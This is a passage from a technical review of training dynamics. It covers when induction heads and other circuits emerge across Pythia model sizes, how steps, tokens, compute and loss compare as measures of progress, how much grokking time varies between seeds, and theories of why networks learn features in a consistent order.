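The idea that size makes no difference to timing comes from research on induction heads. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much each one gained from having more context, by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. The gain was less than 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion tokens it had reached about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed during the same period as this rise. The pattern was the same at many model sizes.

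The evidence for the large models was coarse, with only about 15 checkpoints per run. One model could also take twice as many tokens as another and still fall within a window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Architecture affected the timing too. When Olsson and colleagues let each head mix in information from the preceding token directly, the gain came earlier in models with two or more layers.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) extended the claim to other heads. The researchers tested Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on four simple tasks. In one, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should prefer "Mary" to "John". In models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, they also searched each checkpoint for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance,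 and looked for known types of attention head in it.

In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens. Successor heads, which raise the probability of "Friday" after "Thursday", emerged at a similar time. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Copy-suppression heads, which make repeated words less likely, appeared in the same period but at varying speeds.

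The heads appeared as the models learned the tasks, or just before, which suggests that the heads made the tasks possible. But the search can't find a meaningful circuit until a model has begun to do the task, so a head that had taken on its role earlier would not have counted. The method therefore makes the two dates look closer than they may be.

The roles persisted even when the heads performing them changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover at about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. The main successor head lost its role near the end of training, just as a head in a later layer took it over. Performance on the tasks did not fall.

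To see whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues broke the name task into three steps: detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it, and copy the other name. They scored each step by disabling the heads responsible for it and comparing the damage with the damage from disabling every head that could have contributed. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the copying step, from the time the circuit formed until the end of training. Larger models gave similar results, apart from some differences in which heads detect the repetition. At a score of 50%, other parts of the network still contribute a lot, so the results are good evidence that the main algorithm persisted but weaker evidence that nothing else changed.

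### Larger models that learn earlier

In 2026, Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models acquire particular skills earlier on average. This appears to contradict Tigges and colleagues' finding that models of different sizes learn a task at the same time, even though both groups used Pythia models. Both also cite the theory that models learn the most frequently needed skills first. Tigges and colleagues use it to explain the shared timing, while Baherwani and colleagues suggest that larger models work through the same skills faster. The theory is mainly about order, so it is compatible with either result.

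The only model sizes both studies tested are 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. At those sizes, their results on the name task agree. Tigges and colleagues found that the 410-million-parameter model learned the task faster than the 160-million one, and that the 70-million one never learned it. Their evidence against a size effect comes from larger models. Models between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion were about as slow as the 160-million one. Baherwani and colleagues tested nothing above 410 million. A size effect that levels off around 410 million parameters would fit both sets of results.

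The studies also use different standards. Tigges and colleagues measured how much higher the model scored "Mary" than "John", averaged over 70 sentences. Baherwani and colleagues checked whether "Mary" was the most probable of all possible tokens after one sentence. A model can meet the first standard long before the second, for example if it scores "Mary" above "John" but "the" above both.

"Similar token counts" is also a loose description. On a logarithmic axis that runs to 300 billion tokens, 2 billion and 8 billion look close together, but the second is four times the first. Tigges and colleagues had only one run per size, so the slow learning at 6.9 and 12 billion parameters may be due to chance.

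The most likely explanation for the differing results is that model size affects the timing of some events more than others. Models of every size learn simple repetition early, but they learn to copy a long string or pick out the right name later, if at all. Previous-token heads are a partial exception because they are simple, yet Trott found that they appear somewhat earlier in larger models.

### What counts as the same time

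Whether two models reach a stage at the same time depends on how progress is measured. The table compares two Pythia models at step 1,000, with compute estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, a standard approximation for the number of arithmetic operations in training.

| Measure at step 1,000 | 70M model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2.1 billion | 2.1 billion |
| Share of the run | 0.7% | 0.7% |
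| Tokens per parameter | 30 | 0.75 |
| Compute | 8.8 × 10¹⁷ | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ |

A stage that begins at step 1,000 in both models has the same timing by the first two measures. But the larger model has used 40 times as much compute by then, enough to train the small model to step 40,000.

The share of the run matches only because Pythia's developers trained every size on the same amount of text. Under the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the 70-million-parameter run would have ended at 1.4 billion tokens, before step 700 and perhaps before the model formed strong induction heads. The larger run would have lasted 56 billion tokens, so 2.1 billion tokens would have been nearly 4% of the way through.

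Steps and tokens diverge as soon as the batch size changes. The authors behind *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* measured onset in 35 models with 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters and fitted this formula:

steps at onset = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences in a batch, C is the number of tokens in a sequence and T is a constant. (The paper prints T as 750,000, but its fitted intercept corresponds to about 575,000, the value used here.) Onset means the point at which the heads' scores start to rise sharply, so it comes earlier than the middle of the rise.

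For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives an onset at about step 400, or 0.85 billion tokens. For batches of 16 sequences of 128 tokens, it gives roughly step 10,000, or 21 million tokens. The smaller batches therefore take about 25 times as many steps to reach the onset, but only a fortieth of the text, so the onset doesn't generally come at a fixed step or a fixed token count. Doubling the batch size makes it come 23% earlier in steps but 55% later in tokens.

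Model size had no detectable effect on when induction heads formed. When the researchers added it to the formula, its exponent was −0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.130 to 0.125. Under that interval, a model ten times larger could form them up to 26% earlier or 33% later, but a large effect is unlikely. This is the best evidence for size-independent timing, since the batches varied as well as the models. It is weaker for large models, because the researchers' own runs stopped at 350 million parameters and all the data above that size came from Pythia, which used a single batch size and sequence length.

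### Lining runs up by loss

Loss is an attractive alternative to these measures because it reflects how well a model performs rather than what went into training it. Larger models reach a given loss after fewer tokens, so if a skill appears at a fixed loss, it will appear earlier in larger models. Baherwani and colleagues found that skills did appear earlier in larger models on average.

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) took this approach with six OPT models ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. It compared checkpoints by compute and by perplexity on held-out text rather than by step, because OPT's developers used different batch sizes and numbers of steps for different model sizes.

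Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text, for up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested checkpoints of each model on 12 sets of questions. When they plotted accuracy against training loss, the points from all three sizes fell on the same curve. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and very different amounts of training, largely followed the same curves.

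On eight of the tests, accuracy rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which cover exam questions and mathematical word problems in both languages, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. For the exam questions, the same threshold appeared when performance was measured by the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain it there.

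The loss value of 2.2 applies only to these models, because loss depends on the text and on how the developers divide it into tokens. The checkpoints were about 43 billion tokens apart, and a model would have formed induction heads well before the first one, so the result concerns later skills and can't settle the timing of the early stages. An event that happens at the same token count in models of every size probably happens at different losses, because larger models usually have a lower loss by then.

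Later checks gave mixed results. Du and colleagues read the published curves of the LLaMA models, which other developers had trained on different text. Most points again followed one trend, but during roughly the first tenth of its training, the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models at the same loss. They suspect that smoothing in the published plots caused this, but they had no checkpoints with which to test this.

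Loss may predict when a model of a given size will typically learn something without predicting when a particular run will. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, runs whose losses formed a single cluster had MMLU scores that formed two. The Pythia seeds that learned to copy strings at widely scattered steps presumably had similar losses at each step, too.

### Loss curves with the same shape

The loss curves themselves can also show whether models of different sizes develop alike. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found that the curves of small and large models coincide almost exactly after a simple rescaling:

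ℓ(x) = [L(x · t*) − L₀] / [L(t*) − L₀].

Here t* is the length of the run in tokens, x is the fraction of the run completed, and L is the loss at that point. L₀ is the irreducible loss, an estimate of the loss approached with unlimited size and training. If a run's loss is 0.3 above L₀ a quarter of the way through and 0.2 above it at the end, then ℓ(¼) is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. Every curve ends at 1 by construction, so only the earlier part tests whether the curves match.

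The match depends on how long each model trains. The run length t* has to grow with model size in such a way that each model makes the best use of its compute. To see why, suppose that the loss follows a common pattern:

L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν),

where t is the number of tokens so far and p is the number of parameters, both in suitable units. The second term shrinks with training and the third with model size. Making the best use of compute means keeping these two terms in a fixed ratio at the end of every run. Both then shrink by the same factor in a larger model, and the factor cancels when ℓ divides one loss by another.

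When μ and ν are both ½, the best run length is t* = p. The table shows three hypothetical runs.

| Run | Size | Run length | Loss above L₀ at one quarter | Loss above L₀ at the end | ℓ(¼) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, short run | 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.50 |
| Large model, long run | 100 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.50 |
| Small model, long run | 1 | 100 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.09 |

The first two runs have the same value of ℓ a quarter of the way through training, and they would match at every other point too. In the last run, the small model has done nearly all its learning by the first quarter, so its curve is much flatter. Pythia's small and large models trained on the same number of tokens, so by this reasoning their rescaled curves shouldn't coincide.

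Qiu and colleagues tested transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters on image data and chess games. With a constant learning rate, the rescaled curves of different sizes differed about as much as the losses of different seeds. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the curves differed less than the seeds did for up to the last half of training, an effect they call supercollapse. This happens because the formula divides by each run's final loss. A run whose loss is slightly high by chance late in training usually also ends with a high loss, so the division removes most of that deviation.

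Small mistakes in scaling keep the curves from matching. In simple networks without attention, the curves separated when the researchers used the same learning rate at every width instead of adjusting it, even among small networks whose final losses were nearly identical. For the chess models, the best run length grew as size to the power of 1.02, and raising the exponent to 1.2 separated the curves. Subtracting a value far from L₀ also separated them.

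The result also holds for language models. In *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), the company Cerebras kept the number of tokens per parameter constant across its Celerity models and set the optimizer's timescale, roughly how long each update influences the weights, to its best value. The models' loss curves coincided. The paper reports that the Llama 2 curves don't, because both quantities vary with model size. *Abra* (2026) found that the curves of six image-generating models also coincided, to within the noise, after the first 15% of training.

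This suggests measuring progress by the fraction of the run completed, but mainly for overall loss. If larger models in a family train on more tokens, an induction head that always forms at the same token count will form at a smaller fraction of the run in larger models. The loss curves could still coincide, because the change is brief and the loss averages over many skills. Qiu and colleagues also left out the first billion tokens of their image data when they fitted the pattern above, to avoid irregularities at the start of training. In language models, most of the events in this section happen during that early part of training.

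### What the Pythia models have in common

Pythia models of different sizes may develop on the same timetable because they learn from the same text, or because they share training settings such as batch size and the shape of the learning-rate schedule. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that studying a single model family can't separate these explanations. The induction-head formula shows that the shared batch size matters, since a different batch size would have changed when induction heads began to form.

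The learning rate schedule is a harder problem. In replications of the Pythia recipe, the learning rate rises for 1,430 steps, or 3 billion tokens, and then falls, so it peaks during the period when the heads described by Tigges and colleagues appear. The subspace angle in the PolyPythias probes roughly follows the learning rate, perhaps only because representations rotate faster when the weights change faster.

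Olsson and colleagues checked that the window in which induction heads form didn't coincide with any scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay, so such a change is unlikely to have triggered them. The learning rate could still affect how soon a model reaches that window, because a model that trains at a low rate for its first thousand steps will probably make less progress than one that trains at a high rate.

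*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It studied the readout, the final matrix that turns a model's activations into scores for possible next tokens. In Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the readout changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600. At step 1,000, the 1-billion-parameter model wrongly preferred "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". When the researchers passed the same activations through the readout from the end of training, the model preferred "are". The activations therefore already contained the information needed to choose the right verb, but the readout at step 1,000 couldn't yet use it.

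They then trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. A higher rate made the readout develop earlier and closed the gap between what the activations contained and what the outputs showed, with little effect on the final loss. Each setting had one run, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the models trained on the same text in the same order, so the readout's learning rate alone can change when a skill first becomes visible.

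The shared schedule may explain the timing of stages, but it is a much weaker explanation for their order. The sequence of word statistics that Michaelov and colleagues found in Pythia also appeared in GPT-2 models trained on different text with batches a quarter the size.

Continuing training from different checkpoints at the same fixed learning rate partly controls for the learning rate schedule. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026), a study of how models extend properties from one category to another, did this with several checkpoints from the same run. Differences between the checkpoints then couldn't come from the current learning rate, though they could still reflect earlier learning rates.

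A full test would train several model sizes on the same batches in the same order and change only the warm-up. Suppose a head appears at step 1,000 because the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far has reached a certain total. Qiu and colleagues use such a running total to measure training time in their model of loss curves. With a linear warm-up over 1,430 steps, the total at step 1,000 is 1,000² / (2 × 1,430), or about 350 times the peak rate. If the warm-up took 715 steps, training would reach the same total at step 707, so the head should appear then. If the head instead depends only on how much text the model has processed, it should still appear at step 1,000.

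Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so we couldn't use it to distinguish these outcomes. He et al. halved the warm-up this way in one 31-million-parameter run, but testing whether models of different sizes keep the same timing as each other requires making the same change at several sizes, with several seeds each.

The reverse experiment would keep the schedule and change the text. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* did part of this for induction heads by varying the share of passages containing repeated word pairs while holding the batch size and passage length constant. More repetition made the heads stronger but didn't change when they began to form. That was in a two-layer model, and nobody knows whether the heads for rarer skills behave the same way. Since the early heads form within the first few thousand steps, the runs could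 stop at step 5,000, or 3.5% of a full Pythia run.

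## How much the time of grokking varies between seeds

Grokking is convenient for measuring how much the seed affects timing. It is easy to date because accuracy on unseen cases climbs steeply when it happens, and the runs need little compute. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a model of about 12,000 parameters in roughly a minute per run, which made it practical to use 300 seeds for a single setting, compared with ten per model size in PolyPythias.

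Researchers usually record two points in each run: when training accuracy first reaches 99%, and when accuracy on unseen cases first passes a high threshold, often 95% or 99%. The second is the grokking time, and the gap between the two is the grokking delay. Some settings grok a thousand times faster than others, so the spread across seeds is easiest to compare as a fraction of the mean:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation / mean.

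If five seeds grok at steps 900, 950, 1,000, 1,050 and 1,100, the standard deviation is 79 steps and the coefficient of variation is 8%.

### The spread within one setting

The widest survey so far found the same typical figure. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) tested 384 combinations of task (modular addition or division), network width, amount of training data, learning rate and weight decay. Kataria ran most combinations once but repeated ten of them with five seeds each, and found a median coefficient of variation of 8%.

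The paper's text gives a maximum of 18%, for a setting close to the boundary where a run may not grok within the limit of 150,000 steps. But the paper's table of the ten settings omits that setting, and its largest value is 68%, from a very fast setting in which four of the five seeds grokked, after 350 steps on average. The median is about the same either way. Five seeds give only a rough estimate for any one setting. If grokking times follow a bell curve, a measured 8% is compatible with a true value from 5% to 23%.

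*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) lists the delay of every run, which is more informative. The networks below all learned addition modulo 97 from 20% of the possible sums.

| Network | Delay of each seed, in thousands of steps | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network without attention | 40, 42, 44, 48, 54 | 12% |
| One-layer transformer | 30, 32, 42, 74, 76 | 44% |
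| Two-layer network without attention | 20, 26, 32, 210, none by step 400,000 | Over 100% among the four that grokked |

The two-layer network's mean delay is 72,000 steps, which is far from the delay of any single run. The median, which is 32,000 steps when the failed run is counted as the slowest, is a better summary. The three networks had different learning rates and weight decay, so the table doesn't show that architecture causes the differences in delay.

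Still, the transformer's timing was irregular at every weight decay at which it grokked. At the strongest of these, the mean delay was 24,000 steps in a first test with three seeds and 50,800 in a second with five. Manir and Rupa had chosen that setting as the transformer's best based on the first test.

One late run can account for most of the spread between seeds. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026), five transformers trained on 20% of the sums grokked at steps 9,200, 11,300, 12,000, 12,300 and 26,500. The coefficient of variation is 49% with the last run and 12% without it. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) used 40% of the sums and reports a mean of 3,398 steps with a standard deviation of 361, or 11%. More data may make late runs rarer,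 but the second paper's transformer also had an extra layer.

### Why 1 to 2% of the variance is not a small spread

Kataria also estimates that initialization explains only 1 to 2% of the variance in the logarithm of grokking time. The logarithm makes equal ratios count equally, so a delay from step 1,000 to step 2,000 counts as much as one from step 10,000 to step 20,000. The share is

share = variance between seeds / total variance across the study.

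The share of variance in grokking time due to seeds depends on which settings the researcher included, because differences between settings add to the total variance. Suppose that seeds differ by about 20% in every setting, which is a standard deviation of 0.2 in the natural logarithm. If the settings have a standard deviation of 1.5, so that a typical one is 4.5 times faster or slower than the middle, seeds account for 1.7% of the variance. If the settings' standard deviation is only 0.3, seeds account for 31%. In a study of one setting, they account for all of it. The uncertainty about when a particular run will grok is the same in each case.

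Kataria's settings were very different from each other, with delays from 100 steps to over 100,000. The fitted formula is

grokking time ∝ H^(−0.27) × D^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64),

where H is the network's width, D the fraction of all possible questions in the training data, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Doubling the data makes grokking about four times faster, while doubling the width makes it only 1.2 times faster. When Kataria fitted a more detailed version without one level of a setting and then predicted the runs at that level, the typical error was a factor of 1.4 to 1.6. That is far more than 8%, so most of the error comes from the formula and not from the seeds.

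### Grokking as a success rate

At some settings, the seed affects whether a run groks at all, so an average grokking time leaves out the runs that fail. Ootani instead reports the share of seeds that succeed, counting a run as a success if its accuracy on unseen cases ever reaches 70%. All of Ootani's runs start from the same pretrained weights, and the seed changes which examples the model trains on and in what order, so these results don't measure the effect of initialization.

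When networks were trained to add two digits modulo 10 with a weight decay of 0.1, all ten seeds grokked, between about epoch 320 and epoch 760 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). In a larger sample at the same setting, 86 of 100 seeds grokked. At that rate, all the seeds in a ten-seed study would grok 22% of the time, making the setting look completely reliable.

The success rate depends heavily on weight decay and on coverage, which is the fraction of all possible questions that appear in the training data. The coverage results below are for a harder task, (a·b + c·d) modulo 10.

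| Setting varied | Value | Seeds that grokked |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0 | 2 of 10 |
| | 0.01 | 81 of 300 |
| | 0.1 | 86 of 100 |
| | 1.0 | 0 of 10 |
| Coverage | about 8% | 0 of 10 |
| | 20% | 4 of 10 |
| | 30% | 10 of 10 |

The coverage needed also depends on the task. At 20% coverage, all ten seeds grokked when the answers were modulo 8 instead of modulo 10. Ootani attributes this mainly to the number of answers the model has to distinguish, since changing the formula to (a+b)·(c+d) made little difference.

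Manir and Rupa found a similar window for weight decay in a four-layer network, with three seeds at each value. At 0.00001 no seed grokked, and at 0.00005 one did. All three grokked at each of the three values tested between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.002 the network couldn't fit its training data. Inside the window, the mean delay fell from 220,000 steps to 25,000 as weight decay increased, but its coefficient of variation stayed between 16% and 20%. The one seed that grokked at 0.00005 had a delay of 388,000 steps in a run limited to 400,000, so the other two may have grokked in a longer run.

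Timing is therefore fairly regular well inside the range of settings that produce grokking, at least in networks without attention, but at the edge of that range the seed can determine whether grokking happens. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) suggests a reason. On this account, weight decay favours whichever solution needs smaller weights, memorizing or generalizing. Memorizing needs larger weights as the dataset grows, so weight decay favours generalizing once the dataset exceeds a critical size. That size varies with the initial weights, so a dataset near the average critical size is large enough for some seeds but not others, while a much larger one is enough for every seed.

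Theory also supports treating success as a probability. For a simplified model, *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (2022) derives a probability of grokking that rises with more examples and stronger regularization.

The irregular transformers are one exception to this regularity. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) found another on a task from the physics of magnets. Seeds varied slightly more as the researchers changed the scale of the weights to make grokking more pronounced, and one seed in ten persistently failed.

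Ootani also describes three conclusions from early runs that turned out to be wrong. The first was that (a·b + c·d) modulo 10 was too hard for the model, because all ten seeds failed at 8% coverage. More seeds alone would not have corrected this, but the model learned the task with more data, and some seeds succeeded with stronger weight decay. The other two were that changing the number of processor threads, or moving from a CPU to a GPU, sharply reduced grokking. In paired tests with 300 and 100 seeds, these changes altered which seeds succeeded but had no detectable effect on how many did.

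### How large a model must be for every seed to grok

A network may not grok because it never generalizes, or because it generalizes immediately, without memorizing first. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) looked for the smallest transformer that shows a delay between memorizing and generalizing in every seed. They trained ten seeds at each of many sizes on division modulo a prime p, using half of the possible questions, and recorded the shortest delay among the ten. They counted a size as consistently grokking only if that delay was above zero.

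They explain the threshold as a race between memorization and generalization. To time memorization on its own, they trained the same models on random answers, which follow no rule. Larger models both memorized and generalized faster, but memorization time fell more steeply with size. Small models therefore found the rule first and showed no delay, while large ones memorized first and grokked later. Across ten primes, the model sizes at which the two times were equal ranked in nearly the same order as the observed thresholds (a rank correlation of 0.988), although the observed threshold was typically about 32% lower.

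A larger prime means more data to memorize, which slows memorization. Song and Ye extended their fitted curves for the two times and found that they stopped crossing at about p = 168, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193. Beyond that point, no size should grok in every seed. This prediction was roughly right. A few sizes still grokked in every seed at p = 173, 181 and 191, but none of those tested did at 193, 197 or 199.

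Some seeds may still grok at those larger primes, because a single seed without a delay disqualifies a size. The threshold also depends on how many seeds the researchers train. If each seed had a 90% chance of a delay at some size, ten seeds would all have a delay 35% of the time, but thirty seeds would all have a delay only 4% of the time.

### Forecasting when a run will grok

Some of the variation between runs might be predictable from measurements taken during training. One candidate is the size of the weights. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the squared size V shrinks after memorization, and the network groks at about the time it reaches a threshold V*:

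delay ≈ ln(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ).

Here V_mem is the squared size at memorization, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay and κ a measured correction of about 0.25. With η = 0.001, λ = 1, V_mem = 11,900 and V* = 2,500, the predicted delay is about 3,100 steps.

After calibration on one setting, the formula predicted grokking delays in 26 runs with other learning rates and weight decays. Its average error was 17.7%, even though the longest delay was 41 times the shortest. Delays differed by about 20% between seeds within one setting. If that figure is a coefficient of variation and the delays are normally distributed, predicting the true mean of every setting would still give an average error of 16%. Seed variation would then account for nearly all of the formula's error in these runs. The formula did much worse on a smaller task (p = 53), with an average error of 67%.

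This formula also conflicts with Kataria's results. Under the formula, doubling the weight decay should halve the delay, but in Kataria's study it reduced the grokking time by only 36%. The two studies used different networks, so both findings could be correct for the networks tested.

The spectral entropy study by Truong and colleagues uses the network's activations instead. The researchers measure how much the activations vary along each of d independent directions, and convert these amounts into shares p₁ to p_d that add up to 1. The normalized spectral entropy is

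H = −(Σ pₖ ln pₖ) / ln d.

It is 1 when the variation is spread evenly over all directions and 0 when it lies along only one. In ten seeds, H fell from about 0.78 at the start of training to an average of 0.609 at grokking. The fitted forecast is

steps remaining ≈ 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65.

At H = 0.70, the formula predicts grokking in about 4,700 steps. But it explains only 54% of the variance in that time, and its 95% interval is roughly 6,000 steps either way, so grokking could be imminent or more than 10,000 steps away. The researchers attribute most of the unexplained 46% to differences between seeds. They also report an average error of 4.1%, but this applies to forecasts made just before grokking.

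Wang and colleagues tried the simpler task of raising an alarm before a run groks. Their method tracks the probabilities the model gives to the right answers and looks for periods when these change unusually. On new seeds, it detected four of five grokking runs, a median of 1,068 steps in advance, but it also raised an alarm in half of the runs that never grokked. On another group of seeds, with the same alarm threshold, it detected none of the grokking runs.

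## Why the order of learning could be the same in every run

The random seed can affect when a network learns something, and sometimes whether it learns it at all. The order of learning is more consistent, as Liu and colleagues found when they compared language models. Theorists have proposed two explanations: that networks learn the strongest patterns in their data first, and that they learn the simplest statistics first. In either case, the order would depend on the data, whose overall statistics are the same for every seed.

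### Strong patterns before weak ones

Deep linear networks only multiply their input by two or more weight matrices. They can't compute anything a single matrix couldn't, but they learn differently, because the weights of one layer multiply those of the next. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives formulas for how such a network changes during training.

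The analysis first splits the data into components using singular value decomposition, a standard method. Each component links a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs, and has a strength s. Suppose a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals). The strongest component is what all four have in common (s = 2.65), followed by the difference between animals and plants (s = 1.73). The differences between canary and salmon and between oak and rose each have a strength of 1.

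In a network with two layers of weights, let a be the strength with which the first layer passes on a component, and b the same for the second layer. The component then appears in the output with strength u = ab, and its error is ½(s − ab)². Gradient descent changes a and b in proportion to the slope of this error:

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab).

Time is in units of 1 divided by the learning rate, so one unit is 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. If a and b are equal, which is a reasonable approximation when both start small, u grows as follows:

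du/dt = a(db/dt) + b(da/dt) = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u).

This equation produces both the plateau and the drop in the loss. At first u is close to zero, so the right-hand side is too. The component grows exponentially at a rate of about 2s, but exponential growth from one millionth stays invisible for a long time. Once u is a noticeable fraction of s, it rises quickly and the loss drops. Growth stops as u approaches s. Starting from u₀, the component reaches half its final strength at

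t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / (2s).

The table gives the times for the four items when every component starts at one millionth.

| Component | Strength | Reaches 10% | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all four | 2.65 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Animals or plants | 1.73 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Canary or salmon | 1.00 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Oak or rose | 1.00 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 8.0 |

The network has nearly finished learning what all four have in common before it begins to separate animals from plants. Random differences in u₀ have little effect on this order because only the logarithm of u₀ enters the formula. A component that starts ten times larger is learned in only about a sixth less time. But the last two components are equally strong, so whichever happens to start larger is learned first.

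Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, used a similar set of animals and plants to explain why children learn broad categories before narrow ones. They also predicted temporary errors. In the example above, the network's score for "the salmon can fly" starts at 0, rises to 0.5 when the network can recognize animals but can't yet tell a salmon from a canary, and returns to 0 by the end of training. Runs that learn the components in the same order make the same temporary errors. The wrong answers that the Pythia seeds probably share at around step 1,000 may have a similar cause.

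The stages exist only because the layers multiply each other. With a single matrix, the growth equation is du/dt = s − u, and every component reaches half its final strength s at t = 0.69, however large s is.

The theory determines only the order in which the network learns the components. Its formulas hold for any rotation of the hidden layer, so two runs can learn the components on the same schedule while spreading each one over different neurons.

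Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with 100 simulations from random initial weights and found it a reasonable approximation. A network with nonlinear neurons followed similar curves on the same task, but they warned that the similarity probably depends on the task.

### How random weights line up with the data

The growth equation assumes that each component has its own path through the network. Random initial weights mix the components, so they must separate before the equation applies. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) describes how this happens when the output weights start at zero and the input weights start with random directions and a small size that depends on a number ρ.

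Training then has two phases. In the first, the directions turn towards the components of the data, while the loss stays where it was. The length of this phase doesn't depend on ρ. In the second, the components grow, strongest first, and a component of strength s appears at about

t = ln(1/ρ) / (2s).

With ρ = 10⁻⁸, a component of strength 2 appears at t = 4.6 and one of strength 1 at t = 9.2. A smaller ρ delays the second phase but not the first, so when the initial weights are small enough, the directions line up with the data well before the loss begins to fall. This helps explain how different random weights can lead to the same sequence of stages.

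In very large networks with many components of similar strength, the separate drops in loss merge into a continuous decline. A network can therefore learn its components in a strict order even when its loss curve is smooth.

### Dormant and active neurons

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, extended this picture to two-layer networks whose neurons can be nonlinear. They approximate training from small initial weights with a repeating procedure:

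1. Every neuron starts dormant, with weights so small that it hardly affects the output.
2. Each dormant neuron turns in a direction that increases its utility. Utility is the average, over all inputs, of the neuron's output multiplied by the network's remaining error. It is calculated with the neuron's weights rescaled to a total size of 1.
3. The neuron grows at a rate that depends on its utility. When its accumulated utility (the total over time) reaches a threshold, the neuron becomes active and the loss drops.
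4. The active neurons adjust together until the loss stops falling. The remaining error no longer contains the feature they have learned, so the dormant neurons have new utilities, and the procedure repeats.

The threshold depends on the neuron's initial size and on a number κ (kappa). Roughly, κ counts how many weights multiply each other in the output of a small neuron. In a two-layer linear network an input weight multiplies an output weight, so κ = 2. If such a neuron already points in the right direction, its utility U is constant and its size grows exponentially at the rate 2ηU, where η is the learning rate. It becomes active when its size reaches 1, so the first jump comes at

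jump time = −ln(initial size) / (2ηU).

Suppose two neurons start at size 0.001 and are aligned with different features, whose utilities are 1.0 and 0.5. With η = 1, the jump times are 3.45 and 6.91. For the weaker feature to come first, its neuron would have to start above 0.0316, or about 32 times as large as the other. If the utilities are 1.0 and 0.95, it would only have to start about 1.4 times as large. The data therefore determine the order when the utilities are well separated, but the seed can change it when they are nearly equal.

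Smaller initial weights make the order more reliable when κ = 2. At an initial size of one millionth, the weaker neuron would have to start 1,000 times larger in the first case and twice as large in the second.

When three weights multiply each other, this protection disappears. The formula for κ = 3 is

jump time = (1/initial size − 1) / (3ηU),

so doubling a small neuron's initial size roughly halves its jump time. A feature with half the utility comes first if it starts just over twice as large, and making all the initial weights smaller doesn't help. The last column of the table shows how often the weaker feature would come first if each initial size were 0.001 times an independent draw from a standard bell curve, ignoring the sign.

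| κ | Utilities | How much larger the weaker feature must start | Runs in which it comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 and 0.5 | 32 times | Under 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.0 and 0.95 | 1.4 times | 38% |
| 3 | 1.0 and 0.5 | 2.0 times | 30% |
| 3 | 1.0 and 0.95 | 1.05 times | 48% |

This matters for transformers because the simplest attention heads have κ = 3. But these percentages are for one neuron per feature. In a network with many heads, each feature needs only one head with a good start, which should make the order more regular.

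Kunin and colleagues applied their method to a simplified transformer that has attention but lacks the usual softmax step, which turns attention scores into proportions. The model learned to fit a linear relationship from examples in its input, one direction at a time, starting with the direction in which the inputs varied most. A direction with twice the variance has four times the utility. All the dormant heads turn towards the same direction, and the first to reach the threshold learns it. The data can therefore determine the order in which the model learns the directions, even though the seed determines which head learns each one.

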